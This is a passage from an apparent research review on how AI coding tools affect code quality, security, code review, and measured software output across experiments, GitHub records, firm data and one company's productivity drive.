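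The second phase was a randomised trial. Each of 75 new developers received somebody else's solution and extended the recipe search again, this time without AI. The 40 who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who inherited code written without AI took 173. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the trial does not show whether inheriting such code helps or harms.

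Measures of quality were also close. CodeHealth, a score out of 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow, averaged 8.49 for the extended AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the rest. Borg works at CodeScene, the company that sells this measure. The tests covered a median of 70% of the lines in both groups. In a second statistical analysis, CodeHealth was about 0.1 points higher when the original author was a habitual AI user.

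The trial could have detected a large effect but was unlikely to detect a small one. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The task times were also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks and many had to estimate how long they had worked.

The amount of code may matter more than its style. In the first phase, the median AI user added 123 lines, fewer than the 166 added by the median developer without AI. But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, one of them over 10,000, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Borg and colleagues warn that code can be easy to read file by file and still become unmanageable in bulk, but an experiment on one small application can't test this.

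Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, and nobody could ask its author about it, although the next engineer on a working team often can. The design therefore misses another possible harm. If authors understand AI-written code less well, as the experiments by Oertel and Balepur suggest, they will be able to explain less of it to colleagues, even though the code itself may look no worse.

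### Security faults

Security is a hard test of over-reliance because insecure code often does what its user wants. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) recounts the earliest well-known experiment on people, by Perry and colleagues in 2022. Developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Assistants were much weaker then, so the result is better evidence of how people can misplace their confidence than of how often current models make mistakes.

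A newer experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), had different results. In it, 44 professional developers worked with ready-made security functions, using Copilot on some tasks but not others. Copilot helped them produce working code, especially on the more complex tasks, but no participant produced a fully secure solution with or without it. Copilot therefore can't have been the only cause of the insecure code. However, because there were no fully secure solutions even without Copilot, counting them couldn't have shown that Copilot made security worse.

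The researchers had told participants that they would assess the code for security. Even so, only a few participants mentioned security while working with Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. Engineers can ask the model to guard against a danger or test for it, but they will probably stop once the code works if the danger doesn't occur to them.

Experience may not protect against this. *From Preventive to Reactive* combined interviews with observed coding sessions in which 15 professional engineers used AI assistants. The assistants produced plausible code that lacked security measures unless the engineers explicitly asked for them. Engineers who had learned to work before AI did not reliably do better than those who had always worked with it. With 15 people and no comparison group, the study can show how such faults get through, but not whether AI makes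 them more common.

### Reviewers who see an AI review first

Code review should catch some of what authors miss, but reviewers can over-rely on AI too. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs containing planted problems, from duplicated code to logic errors. They analysed 72 reviews in three equal groups. Developers started from scratch in the first group, from a GPT-4 review in the second, and in the third from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted problem and passed off as automatic.

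Reviewers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those who worked from scratch, but the extra issues were mostly minor. The median reviewer found half of the planted problems either way.

That result is disappointing, because GPT-4's reviews had already pointed out 42% of the planted problems on average. If reviewers had found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, the total would have been about 71%. This estimate is probably too high, since people and models are likely to spot the same easy problems. Still, Tufano and colleagues concluded that reviewers had added very little. The reviewers concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on, whereas people working from scratch looked in more varied places. GPT-4 missed one bug in which a program converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16, and reviewers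 who focus on the lines it commented on may miss such bugs too.

Reviewers saved no time with either GPT-4's review or the perfect one, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither review made them more confident. A better tool would help reviewers find more faults, as the perfect review did, but they would still have to spend time checking its comments. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has finished.

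Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar of two tools, one that presented an AI review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial compared preferences rather than the number of defects found, so it doesn't contradict Tufano's result. It does suggest that a team could choose the more convenient arrangement without noticing that its reviewers had stopped looking for some problems.

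Reviewers may also behave differently if they believe a model wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as the output of an invented AI tool. The label led reviewers to spend more time on the code but did not change how they scrutinised it.

### An hour's work and years of use

All of these experiments lasted hours or days, and most used tools that engineers have since replaced. Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant from 2024, and they expect an agent to reduce learning further because the engineer does even less of the work. Their participants also had little reason to learn Trio, which they might never use again. An engineer who needed it every week would have many chances to learn what they had missed, but could also keep handing the work to the assistant.

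An hour-long trial can't distinguish between these two futures. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that lower scores after one assisted task don't establish a lasting loss of skill. They also don't show that experienced engineers forget what they already know, since Shen and Tamkin tested new knowledge. To measure either effect, researchers would have to follow the same engineers for years and test them regularly without AI, while the tools and the engineers' jobs kept changing.

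Records of past behaviour cover longer periods than experiments but make causes harder to identify. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared cohorts of competitive programmers and found that the newer cohorts practised in a different style, consistent with AI help. The change did not come from established programmers taking up AI or from differences in skill. But the study could not establish that AI caused it, and a change in practice style does not by itself show a loss of ability.

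## From more code to finished software: records from many firms

Experiments can measure how long a coding task takes, but code has to pass through several more steps before it reaches a customer. Two teams of economists have followed AI-assisted code through those steps. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the internal records of several hundred companies. Both found large increases in code and much smaller increases in finished software, and both attributed the difference to steps that still depend on people.

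### The weak-link model

Economists call a step a weak link if it limits the output of a whole process no matter how fast the other steps become. An agent might fix a broken export button in five minutes, but customers still have to wait for someone to review the fix and for the team to release it.

Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each stage after the first, developers combine the output of the stage below, *x*, with further effort of their own, *e*, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. The output of the stage is

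*y* = [α*x*^ρ + (1 − α)*e*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The share α sets the weight of each input, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *x* becomes 1% cheaper relative to *e*, a cost-minimizing firm will raise the ratio of *x* to *e* by about σ%. When σ is large, plentiful code can make up for scarce review. As σ approaches zero, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions, so code beyond what people can handle adds nothing.

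Now suppose AI multiplies *x* by a factor *A* while human effort stays the same. Output then grows by the factor

*G* = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ),

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when *x* rises by 1% from its starting level.

Take equal weights, so that θ = 0.5, and an elasticity of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling the code gives

*G* = (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

a gain of 21%. With unlimited code the first term vanishes and *G* is about 1.26. The first doubling therefore brings most of the gain that code alone can ever bring. The result depends heavily on σ, though. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited code would double output, and at 0.75 it would multiply output by eight.

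The formula holds human effort and the organisation of the work fixed, but firms can change both. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that can hand several consecutive steps to AI and have a person check only the last one. Suppose a job has four steps, each check takes ten minutes, and a failed check means redoing everything since the previous one. If the AI gets each step right half the time, checking after every step takes an average of 80 minutes, and checking only at the end takes 160. If it gets each step right nine times in ten, checking after every step takes about 44 minutes on average, and checking only at the end takes about 15. A single check at the end takes less time once the AI gets more than about 63% of steps right, so a modest improvement in a model can make it worthwhile for a firm to reorganise and produce a sudden gain.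 Code review would save less time, because a reviewer needs longer to read four steps' worth of code than one.

### How a queue magnifies small changes

The weak-link model describes how much work a team finishes. Queueing theory describes how long each piece of work takes to get through. Suppose a reviewer can clear an average of μ requests a day, while λ requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. In the simplest model of such a queue, the mean turnaround in days, including both the wait and the review, is

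*W* = 1/(μ − λ).

A reviewer who can clear 10 requests a day and receives 8 has a mean turnaround of half a day. At 9.5 requests a day, the mean turnaround is two days. A 19% increase in requests quadruples the turnaround because the reviewer has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy morning. At 10 or more requests a day, the queue grows without limit.

Turnaround also rises to two days if 8 requests still arrive each day but poorer drafts slow the reviewer from 10 requests a day to 8.5. We therefore can't tell from a longer turnaround whether reviewers are getting more requests or harder ones.

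It also doesn't prove that less work gets finished, because the reviewer who receives 9.5 requests a day still completes 9.5 a day, more than before, although each review comes back later. Output suffers if the queue keeps growing, authors abandon changes while they wait, or revisions take up time engineers would have spent on other work. Real teams also have several reviewers, who can take urgent requests first or skim when they are busy.

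### What the GitHub records show

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub activity up to March 2026 with Microsoft's confidential records of who used Copilot. They identified most other adopters from traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

The researchers' matched event study tracks the weekly gap between adopters and their matches from a year earlier. They compared activity over the 12 weeks before adoption and chose matches who had made a pull request on the corresponding date, because people often try a new tool when they are already busy. The gap was steady before adoption, jumped afterwards as people experimented, and then settled. The main results come from weeks 21 to 30.

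| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Adding up the three generations gives the paper's headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals combine different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the others from people who took up agents in 2025. The release total also leaves out agents working alone, because they can't publish releases. If they are left out of the commit total too, commits rise by roughly 145%, which is still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

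The percentages are also averages across developers, so people who write little code count as much as people who write a lot. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce 11% more. This matters because supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The second figure is more useful for predicting a company's total output.

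The result for releases is the least certain. The researchers excluded developers who had made no releases shortly before adoption, because there was no baseline to compare them with. Of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters in the analysis of commits, only 2,800 remained in the analysis of releases. The increase in releases may therefore be smaller than the increase in commits partly because the two groups of developers differ. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code's users but barely changed among users of Copilot's supervised agent or Codex. The researchers can't tell whether this difference comes from the tools or from the people who chose them.

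### Could busy periods explain the gains?

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, in which case their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two products that had no AI features: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, a tool for packaging a program with everything it needs to run.

Adopters of GitHub Pro and Docker showed a large burst of activity that faded within weeks. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect, but Docker users continued to make about 23% more commits. Docker may have made them more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias from busy periods. The Docker test also covers 2025 and uses matches from 2024, so its estimate would include any general rise in coding between the two years. The 109% rise in commits with supervised agents is far above that limit. The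 placebo tests don't rule out every difference between people who choose AI and people who don't, but they make it unlikely that a burst of work explains most of the rise.

The timing also makes better models a more plausible explanation than practice for the growing effect. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first weeks, the effect levelled off during the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early Copilot users, whose model stayed the same throughout the period, saw no such rise.

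### Fitting the model to the records

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete directly helps only with writing lines of code. The values of θ and σ that best reproduced the decline from lines to releases were about 0.75 and 0.25.

With these values, applying the formula five times to the 228% rise in lines predicts rises of about 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The fit is fairly close, though the model overestimates pull requests. With the same values, even an unlimited increase in lines of code would raise releases by less than 10%.

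Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which under the model implies that they help with more than writing lines of code. They also produced far more files, commits and pull requests than the formula predicts from the extra lines alone. Demirer and colleagues conclude that each generation of tools has moved the bottleneck further along the development process, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take on later stages.

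Fitting two numbers to five data points can't establish how software production works, and the researchers call the exercise suggestive. They assumed the same elasticity at every stage, although turning lines into files is very different from turning projects into releases. Human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as review, so the fit may be evidence that human work limits output, but it can't show which part of that work is responsible.

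Other explanations for the decline are weaker. Agents write wordy code, which inflates the line count, but this doesn't explain why pull requests rise more than releases. Developers might also split the same work into more commits, but the average number of lines per commit didn't fall.

### More apps without more use

A release may still attract no users, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps and measured their use over the first three months. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though that growth had started before agents arrived. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

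Most of the additional apps attracted almost no users. Total use of each month's new apps did not rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores, and the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Poor quality could explain this, but so could people's limited time for apps and the limited number of places near the top of search results. Better apps could replace worse ones without raising total use, though the researchers argue that such apps would at least have received more than ten ratings. Three months may also be too short for a good app to become known.

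App stores miss much of the software that companies pay for, such as a program that calculates a firm's payroll or an internal tool with 30 users. The GitHub data have a similar gap because they cover public projects. Using internal figures for one month, Demirer and colleagues found that their public traces identified only 24% of the people using agents that work alone, though public work accounted for 73% of the identified people's use. They also had no direct measure of software quality.

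These figures are already old, because the data ended in May and use has certainly grown since. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written article from October, attributes larger estimates to the research behind the earlier figures, with gains of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and 30% in releases among more than 500,000 developers. These estimates may come from a later revision. If they are right, the estimated gain in commits has risen but the gain in releases has not.

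### Inside several hundred firms

Chen and Stratton's data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. Their version of 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. The data link code on services such as GitHub with calendars, staff records and Jira, a program teams use to list and track their tasks.

Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted AI at different times. They argue that early and late adopters are comparable because legal approval, security checks and pilots take longer at some firms than at others for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but a firm might also hurry through those steps because it expects to grow.

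Assistants had small effects. They raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the study measures the effect of a firm adopting a tool, including on employees who never use it.

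Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and epics, which are groups of issues that make up a feature or project. Neither rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Engineers could have been tackling larger issues, which would hide a gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take and found that the average didn't change.

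The August estimates exclude a rise in finished work as large as the rise in code, but agents may still have raised output by a smaller amount. In the equal-weights example, 23% more pull requests would raise output by about 9%, which the estimates can't exclude.

The August abstract also reports longer reviews, more comments and more requests for revision. According to Pipeline Mag, review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The average pull request did not get significantly larger.

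### What changed in the November version

Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the paper that covered 500 companies and 100,000 engineers. The version of 14 November covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), by Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same numbers of firms and engineers. The November results below come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

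| After a firm adopts agents | Version of 4 August | Version of 14 November |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise, above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

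The most important change is in the estimated increase in resolved issues, which is 13.7% in the November version. The August version had ruled out an increase above 12%, so that limit is no longer current. The two versions don't necessarily conflict, because the later one adds five months of use with newer models and covers a different set of firms. The data can't show how much each change contributed. In both versions finished work rises much less than code, but it is no longer fair to summarize the result as more code with no more output.

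Woodruff, who writes about software design, had argued two days earlier that most teams given a lot of AI code approve it without proper scrutiny. The November figures changed his mind about the typical firm. He still suspects that companies that pay for Jellyfish are more disciplined than most, which would make their reviewers unusually careful. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, though these reports, which come from Jira, are a poor measure of serious failures.

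### Is review the cause?

Chen and Stratton conclude that review is the bottleneck. They interviewed a junior engineer on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes. That colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week, so even code written quickly by an agent would still have waited for the next review.

Firms also behaved as if review had become scarce. In the November version, according to Woodruff, the labour devoted to coding fell by 22.7% and the labour devoted to review rose by 43.4%. In the weak-link model, if pull requests rise by 36% and effective review effort rises by 43%, output should rise by between 36% and 43%, but it rose by about 14%. Either an hour of review now accomplishes less, or something besides review is limiting output.

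Greater volume alone would not make an hour of review less productive. In the queue example, extra requests lengthen the wait but not the time spent on each one. In the November data, however, active review time rose by 58.5%, almost as much as waiting time, which rose by 59.9%. Comments also increased, although overloaded reviewers might be expected to skim and leave fewer, and the pull requests were no larger. Interruptions could lengthen a review without adding work, so the timings aren't conclusive, but volume is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Review also did not stop pull requests from rising at these firms, or at the company that He and colleagues studied, where throughput doubled.

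Poorer drafts would explain the pattern better, because a reviewer who finds more faults leaves more comments and sends more work back. If every pull request sent back needs exactly one more reading, then at the August rates, 100 pull requests used to need 113 readings, and the 123 that firms now produce need about 154. Readings therefore rise by 36% while pull requests rise by 23%, before counting any extra time per reading. Pipeline Mag favours this explanation, but it is an inference, since the study measured averages for whole firms and didn't compare AI-written drafts with human ones.

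Stricter review rules could produce much the same figures. The junior engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits had caused outages. Under this rule, a draft of the same quality waits longer and may get more comments, because senior engineers are busy and more demanding. We can't tell from one engineer's account how many firms have done this. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing firms with and without such rules, or by asking reviewers to judge drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.

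If the problem is volume, a firm can move people into review or limit how many pull requests each engineer has open. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports similar advice from Demirer, who suggests smaller teams, more resources for the last stages of a project, and using AI to reduce the bureaucracy around approvals. But reviewers aren't interchangeable. Woodruff notes that 82.8% of reviews in the November data came from people who already knew the code, so a new hire can't add much capacity in the first week.

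Adding reviewers would be an expensive way to deal with poor drafts, because the firm would be paying them to find faults that authors should have caught. Better models would help, and so would requiring authors to test and read generated code before submitting it. If strict rules cause the delay, the firm could let more people approve low-risk changes. That would shorten the queue immediately, but might bring back the outages that led to the rules.

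Review may also be only one of several bottlenecks. An O'Reilly article argues that product decisions, design reviews, testing, compliance and release procedures limited software delivery long before AI arrived. It cites CircleCI's records of 28 million automated build-and-test runs, in which engineers were very active on their own branches while activity on the shared code was flat or falling. If a company's managers approve only 50 new features a year, faster coding and review won't raise that number. Chen and Stratton's count of resolved issues could stay low for the same reason, since engineers can close only the issues that someone has decided to open.

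Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers in 103 open-source projects where agents were active. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, the opposite of what happened at Jellyfish's customers. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider shifts in how people develop software. Agents did seem to lead to much longer pull request descriptions and somewhat better testing. These results suggest that using agents does not always slow review. Without the comparison group, agents could also have seemed responsible for careless reviewing that was spreading anyway.

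Woodruff reports two simulations from the November version. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The model assumes that review is the main limit on output, so these figures estimate the benefit of faster review if that assumption is right, but they are not evidence for it. A firm that doubled its reviewing speed but then had to wait for product decisions would gain far less.

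## Inside one company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would track progress by counting merged pull requests per engineer per month. A later study by He and colleagues uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

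The researchers chose this company because it was close to a best case. It set no budget limit on AI coding tools, encouraged people to experiment, and had many new repositories (stores of a project's code and its history). They therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. Developers mostly used Cursor until the company introduced Claude Code around the time of the email. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

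### How much of the rise came from AI

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers' idle months, rose 2.31-fold. The company therefore hit its target, but these increases include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as new projects, new staff and the pressure of the target.

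To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, which removes fixed differences in skill and seniority, and then compared that change with the change among colleagues who hadn't started. Developers started on different dates, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never did, so the researchers had a comparison group throughout.

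Their preferred calculation uses the equation

log *y* = α + δ + β₁*A* + β₂ log(1 + *C*) + ε,

where *y* is a developer's pull requests in a month, α is that developer's usual level, and δ is whatever raised or lowered output across the whole company that month. *A* is 1 when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, *C* is the number of lines AI had written for them by the end of the previous month, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The estimates of β₁ and β₂ were 0.11 and 0.025. At the amount of use developers had reached by April 2026, the two terms add up to 0.38, and e^0.38 is 1.46. He and colleagues take this 1.46-fold rise as their main estimate. With a cruder control for time, a single step at the date of the email, the figure was 1.72.

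In the equation, the jump at adoption, β₁, is only about 12%, and most of the gain comes from accumulated use. But some of the gain counted as accumulated use may come from simply starting, because a logarithm rises steeply at first. A developer's first 1,000 AI-written lines supply well over half of that gain, and each later doubling of the line count adds only about 1.7% to output.

The month-by-month results show later growth more directly. Output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months with AI, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. But these figures don't control for calendar month, and only people who had adopted AI by July 2025 could have nine months of data.

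Other methods gave weaker results. The table shows the average rise in a developer's pull requests after adoption, estimated without a separate term for accumulated use.

| Method | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Single control for the date of the email | 42% |
| Separate control for every month | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator | 18%, not statistically significant |
| Borusyak imputation estimator | 14%, borderline significance |

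When developers adopt at different times, simpler methods can compare later adopters with early adopters whose output is still rising. The last two methods avoid this known problem by comparing adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted.

He and colleagues argue that this understates the effect. Output surged across the company in early 2026, even among people without recorded AI use, and both methods count that surge as a company-wide trend over time rather than an effect of AI. Their argument holds only if AI caused the surge. It may have, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-adopters had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-authored. Counting them as adopters raises the first estimate in the table from 42% to 51%. The researchers accept that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

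They also couldn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. When they added a fictitious model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to change output about as much as real releases did. The timing in the GitHub records described earlier suggested that better models were the explanation, but at this company each release coincided with a steep rise in use.

### Newer code and higher spending

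Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could easily be chance. The difference is consistent with METR's first trial, in which experienced developers on large, old projects were slower with AI. A bank whose main systems are 20 years old would probably gain less than this company did.

Seniority mattered less. Gains ranged from 27% for the most junior group to 42% for senior engineers, and the differences between engineering grades could have been due to chance. Managers gained 86%, perhaps because many of them had been writing very little code.

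Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per active developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The July figure is low partly because the company had just introduced the tool. If AI caused the entire unadjusted rise in pull requests, the April spending comes to about $37 for each additional pull request. If AI caused only a 1.46-fold rise, it comes to about $61. Both figures exclude other AI tools, the time people spent reviewing the code and the cost of maintaining it.

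### Was the extra work real?

A company that rewards a count may get a higher count without getting more of the work the count was supposed to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, an engineer who used to fix an export button and add its test in one pull request could now submit two. Engineers could stop bundling small changes this way without any cheating.

The researchers found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of files per pull request stayed about the same, so the extra lines may partly reflect wordier code. The evidence on total code is weaker than that on pull requests. With a separate control for every month, adoption led to a statistically significant increase in the number of pull requests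 per developer, but not in the number of lines they changed.

Developers also hadn't simply switched to easy jobs. The researchers used titles and branch names to classify pull requests, and estimated that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's new-feature pull requests had grown 2.1-fold, bug fixes 2.6-fold, and maintenance, such as updating dependencies, 1.9-fold. The growth in maintenance was close to the average for all types. But the researchers couldn't classify a third of the pull requests, and AI writes titles that are easier to classify than people's, which could exaggerate the growth in features and fixes.

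The large rise in bug fixes could mean that developers were clearing old complaints or that new code had more faults. Developers opened more pull requests for bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request than after merging one without that label. They also opened more for new features, by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers couldn't match each fix to the change that had caused the fault, and they call this result suggestive.

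Part of the gain came from longer hours. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month after adoption, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. At April 2026 levels of use, the extra days account for at most about a fifth of the rise in pull requests. Scientific American describes a similar pattern in a report by Multitudes, a company that tracks engineering teams. More than 500 developers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, but also made 19.6% more commits outside their usual hours.

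The target seems to have had little direct effect. Output rose by only about 10% when the email went out, and people who never adopted AI had the same target. However, some developers may have adopted AI when they decided to pursue the target, and the data can't separate the two decisions.

### What happened to review

The company's monthly pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Language-model tools that comment on pull requests took over much of the reviewing.

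| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer's silent approvals, those without any written comment, roughly doubled, while the number of reviews in which they left written comments stayed at about three a month. Reviewers handled most of the extra load without writing anything. This doesn't prove that they skipped the code, since a careful reader may find nothing to say.

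For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. It later produced about 310 in the same amount of time, about 99 of them without human review. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, though their share of the total fell.

AI-labelled pull requests also moved more slowly. The researchers compared them with unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the email, the labelled pull requests took about 15% longer to get a first human review, about 20% longer to go from that review to merging, and 22% longer to go from first commit to merging. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, unlike the pull requests at Jellyfish's customers, which reviewers sent back more often. A general backlog would not explain the difference, since it would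 have delayed both kinds equally. Reviewers may have found AI-written code harder to judge or been more inclined to put it off, though the labelled work may also have been more complex.

Delays grew across the company during 2025. They then eased, mainly because fewer pull requests went through careful human review. Before volume began to climb, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. By then the company was also letting automated reviewers approve some changes without a person.

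### What a flat revert rate misses

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests the company merged and the rate of reverts barely changed. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But because the volume tripled, the number of reverts also rose to about three times what it was.

Engineers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. If they repair the fault with a new pull request instead, the revert rate stays the same. The rate also doesn't reflect security holes that nobody has yet exploited, or code that works but takes the next engineer twice as long to modify. Some faults may also take longer to find because fewer people are reading the code.

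The paper's first version reported that the company reverted AI-labelled pull requests less often than others. In the revision, He and colleagues say the same figure means that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts themselves. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the company undoes AI-written code.

### The same engineers in different weeks

The closest comparison is *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), which followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. It also compared each engineer with themselves, but across weeks with different amounts of Copilot use rather than before and after adoption. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

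Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks without it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of heavy use. The researchers controlled for the time each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers, because people who code for longer use Copilot more and complete more pull requests. The estimates therefore exclude any additional pull requests that engineers completed in time Copilot saved them.

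The 40.5% figure applies only to the weeks of heaviest Copilot use, which made up 22% of the total. Weighting each level of use by how often it occurred gives an average gain of about 23% over not using it, assuming the estimates are causal and the weeks were otherwise similar. That is close to the 22% average rise after adoption in the table above and to the 26% that Cui and colleagues estimated from randomised trials of autocomplete. The tools and methods differ, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

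Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks on the result. Use of Microsoft's AI assistant in programs such as Word and Excel was almost unrelated to pull requests, which suggests that general enthusiasm for AI does not explain the result. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted their teammates' output, so a shared deadline is also an unlikely explanation. Copilot use in the previous or following week added no positive effect.

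The gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, the opposite of what splitting work into smaller pull requests would produce. The gain also grew when the researchers excluded pull requests that changed only documentation or settings. Engineers reviewed more of their colleagues' work in weeks of heavy use, so they hadn't made time for their own code by reviewing less. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured use by days instead of interactions.

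None of these checks can detect every difference between one week's work and the next. An engineer may use Copilot constantly while adding 12 similar forms and finish quickly, then spend the following week looking for a fault without finding it, even with Copilot's help. The forms would have been quicker work than the fault even without Copilot.

### An upper bound from OpenAI's engineers

The research group Epoch AI used public records to study engineers at OpenAI, focusing on 41 core contributors to the repository for Codex, the company's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each merged pull request without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each pull request and added up the results for each contributor by day.

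In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of such work. The share was about 1% in each of the next two quarters, then rose to 5% in early 2026 and 8% in the second quarter of that year. The first figure is based on only two days out of 101, but the later rise is much better supported.

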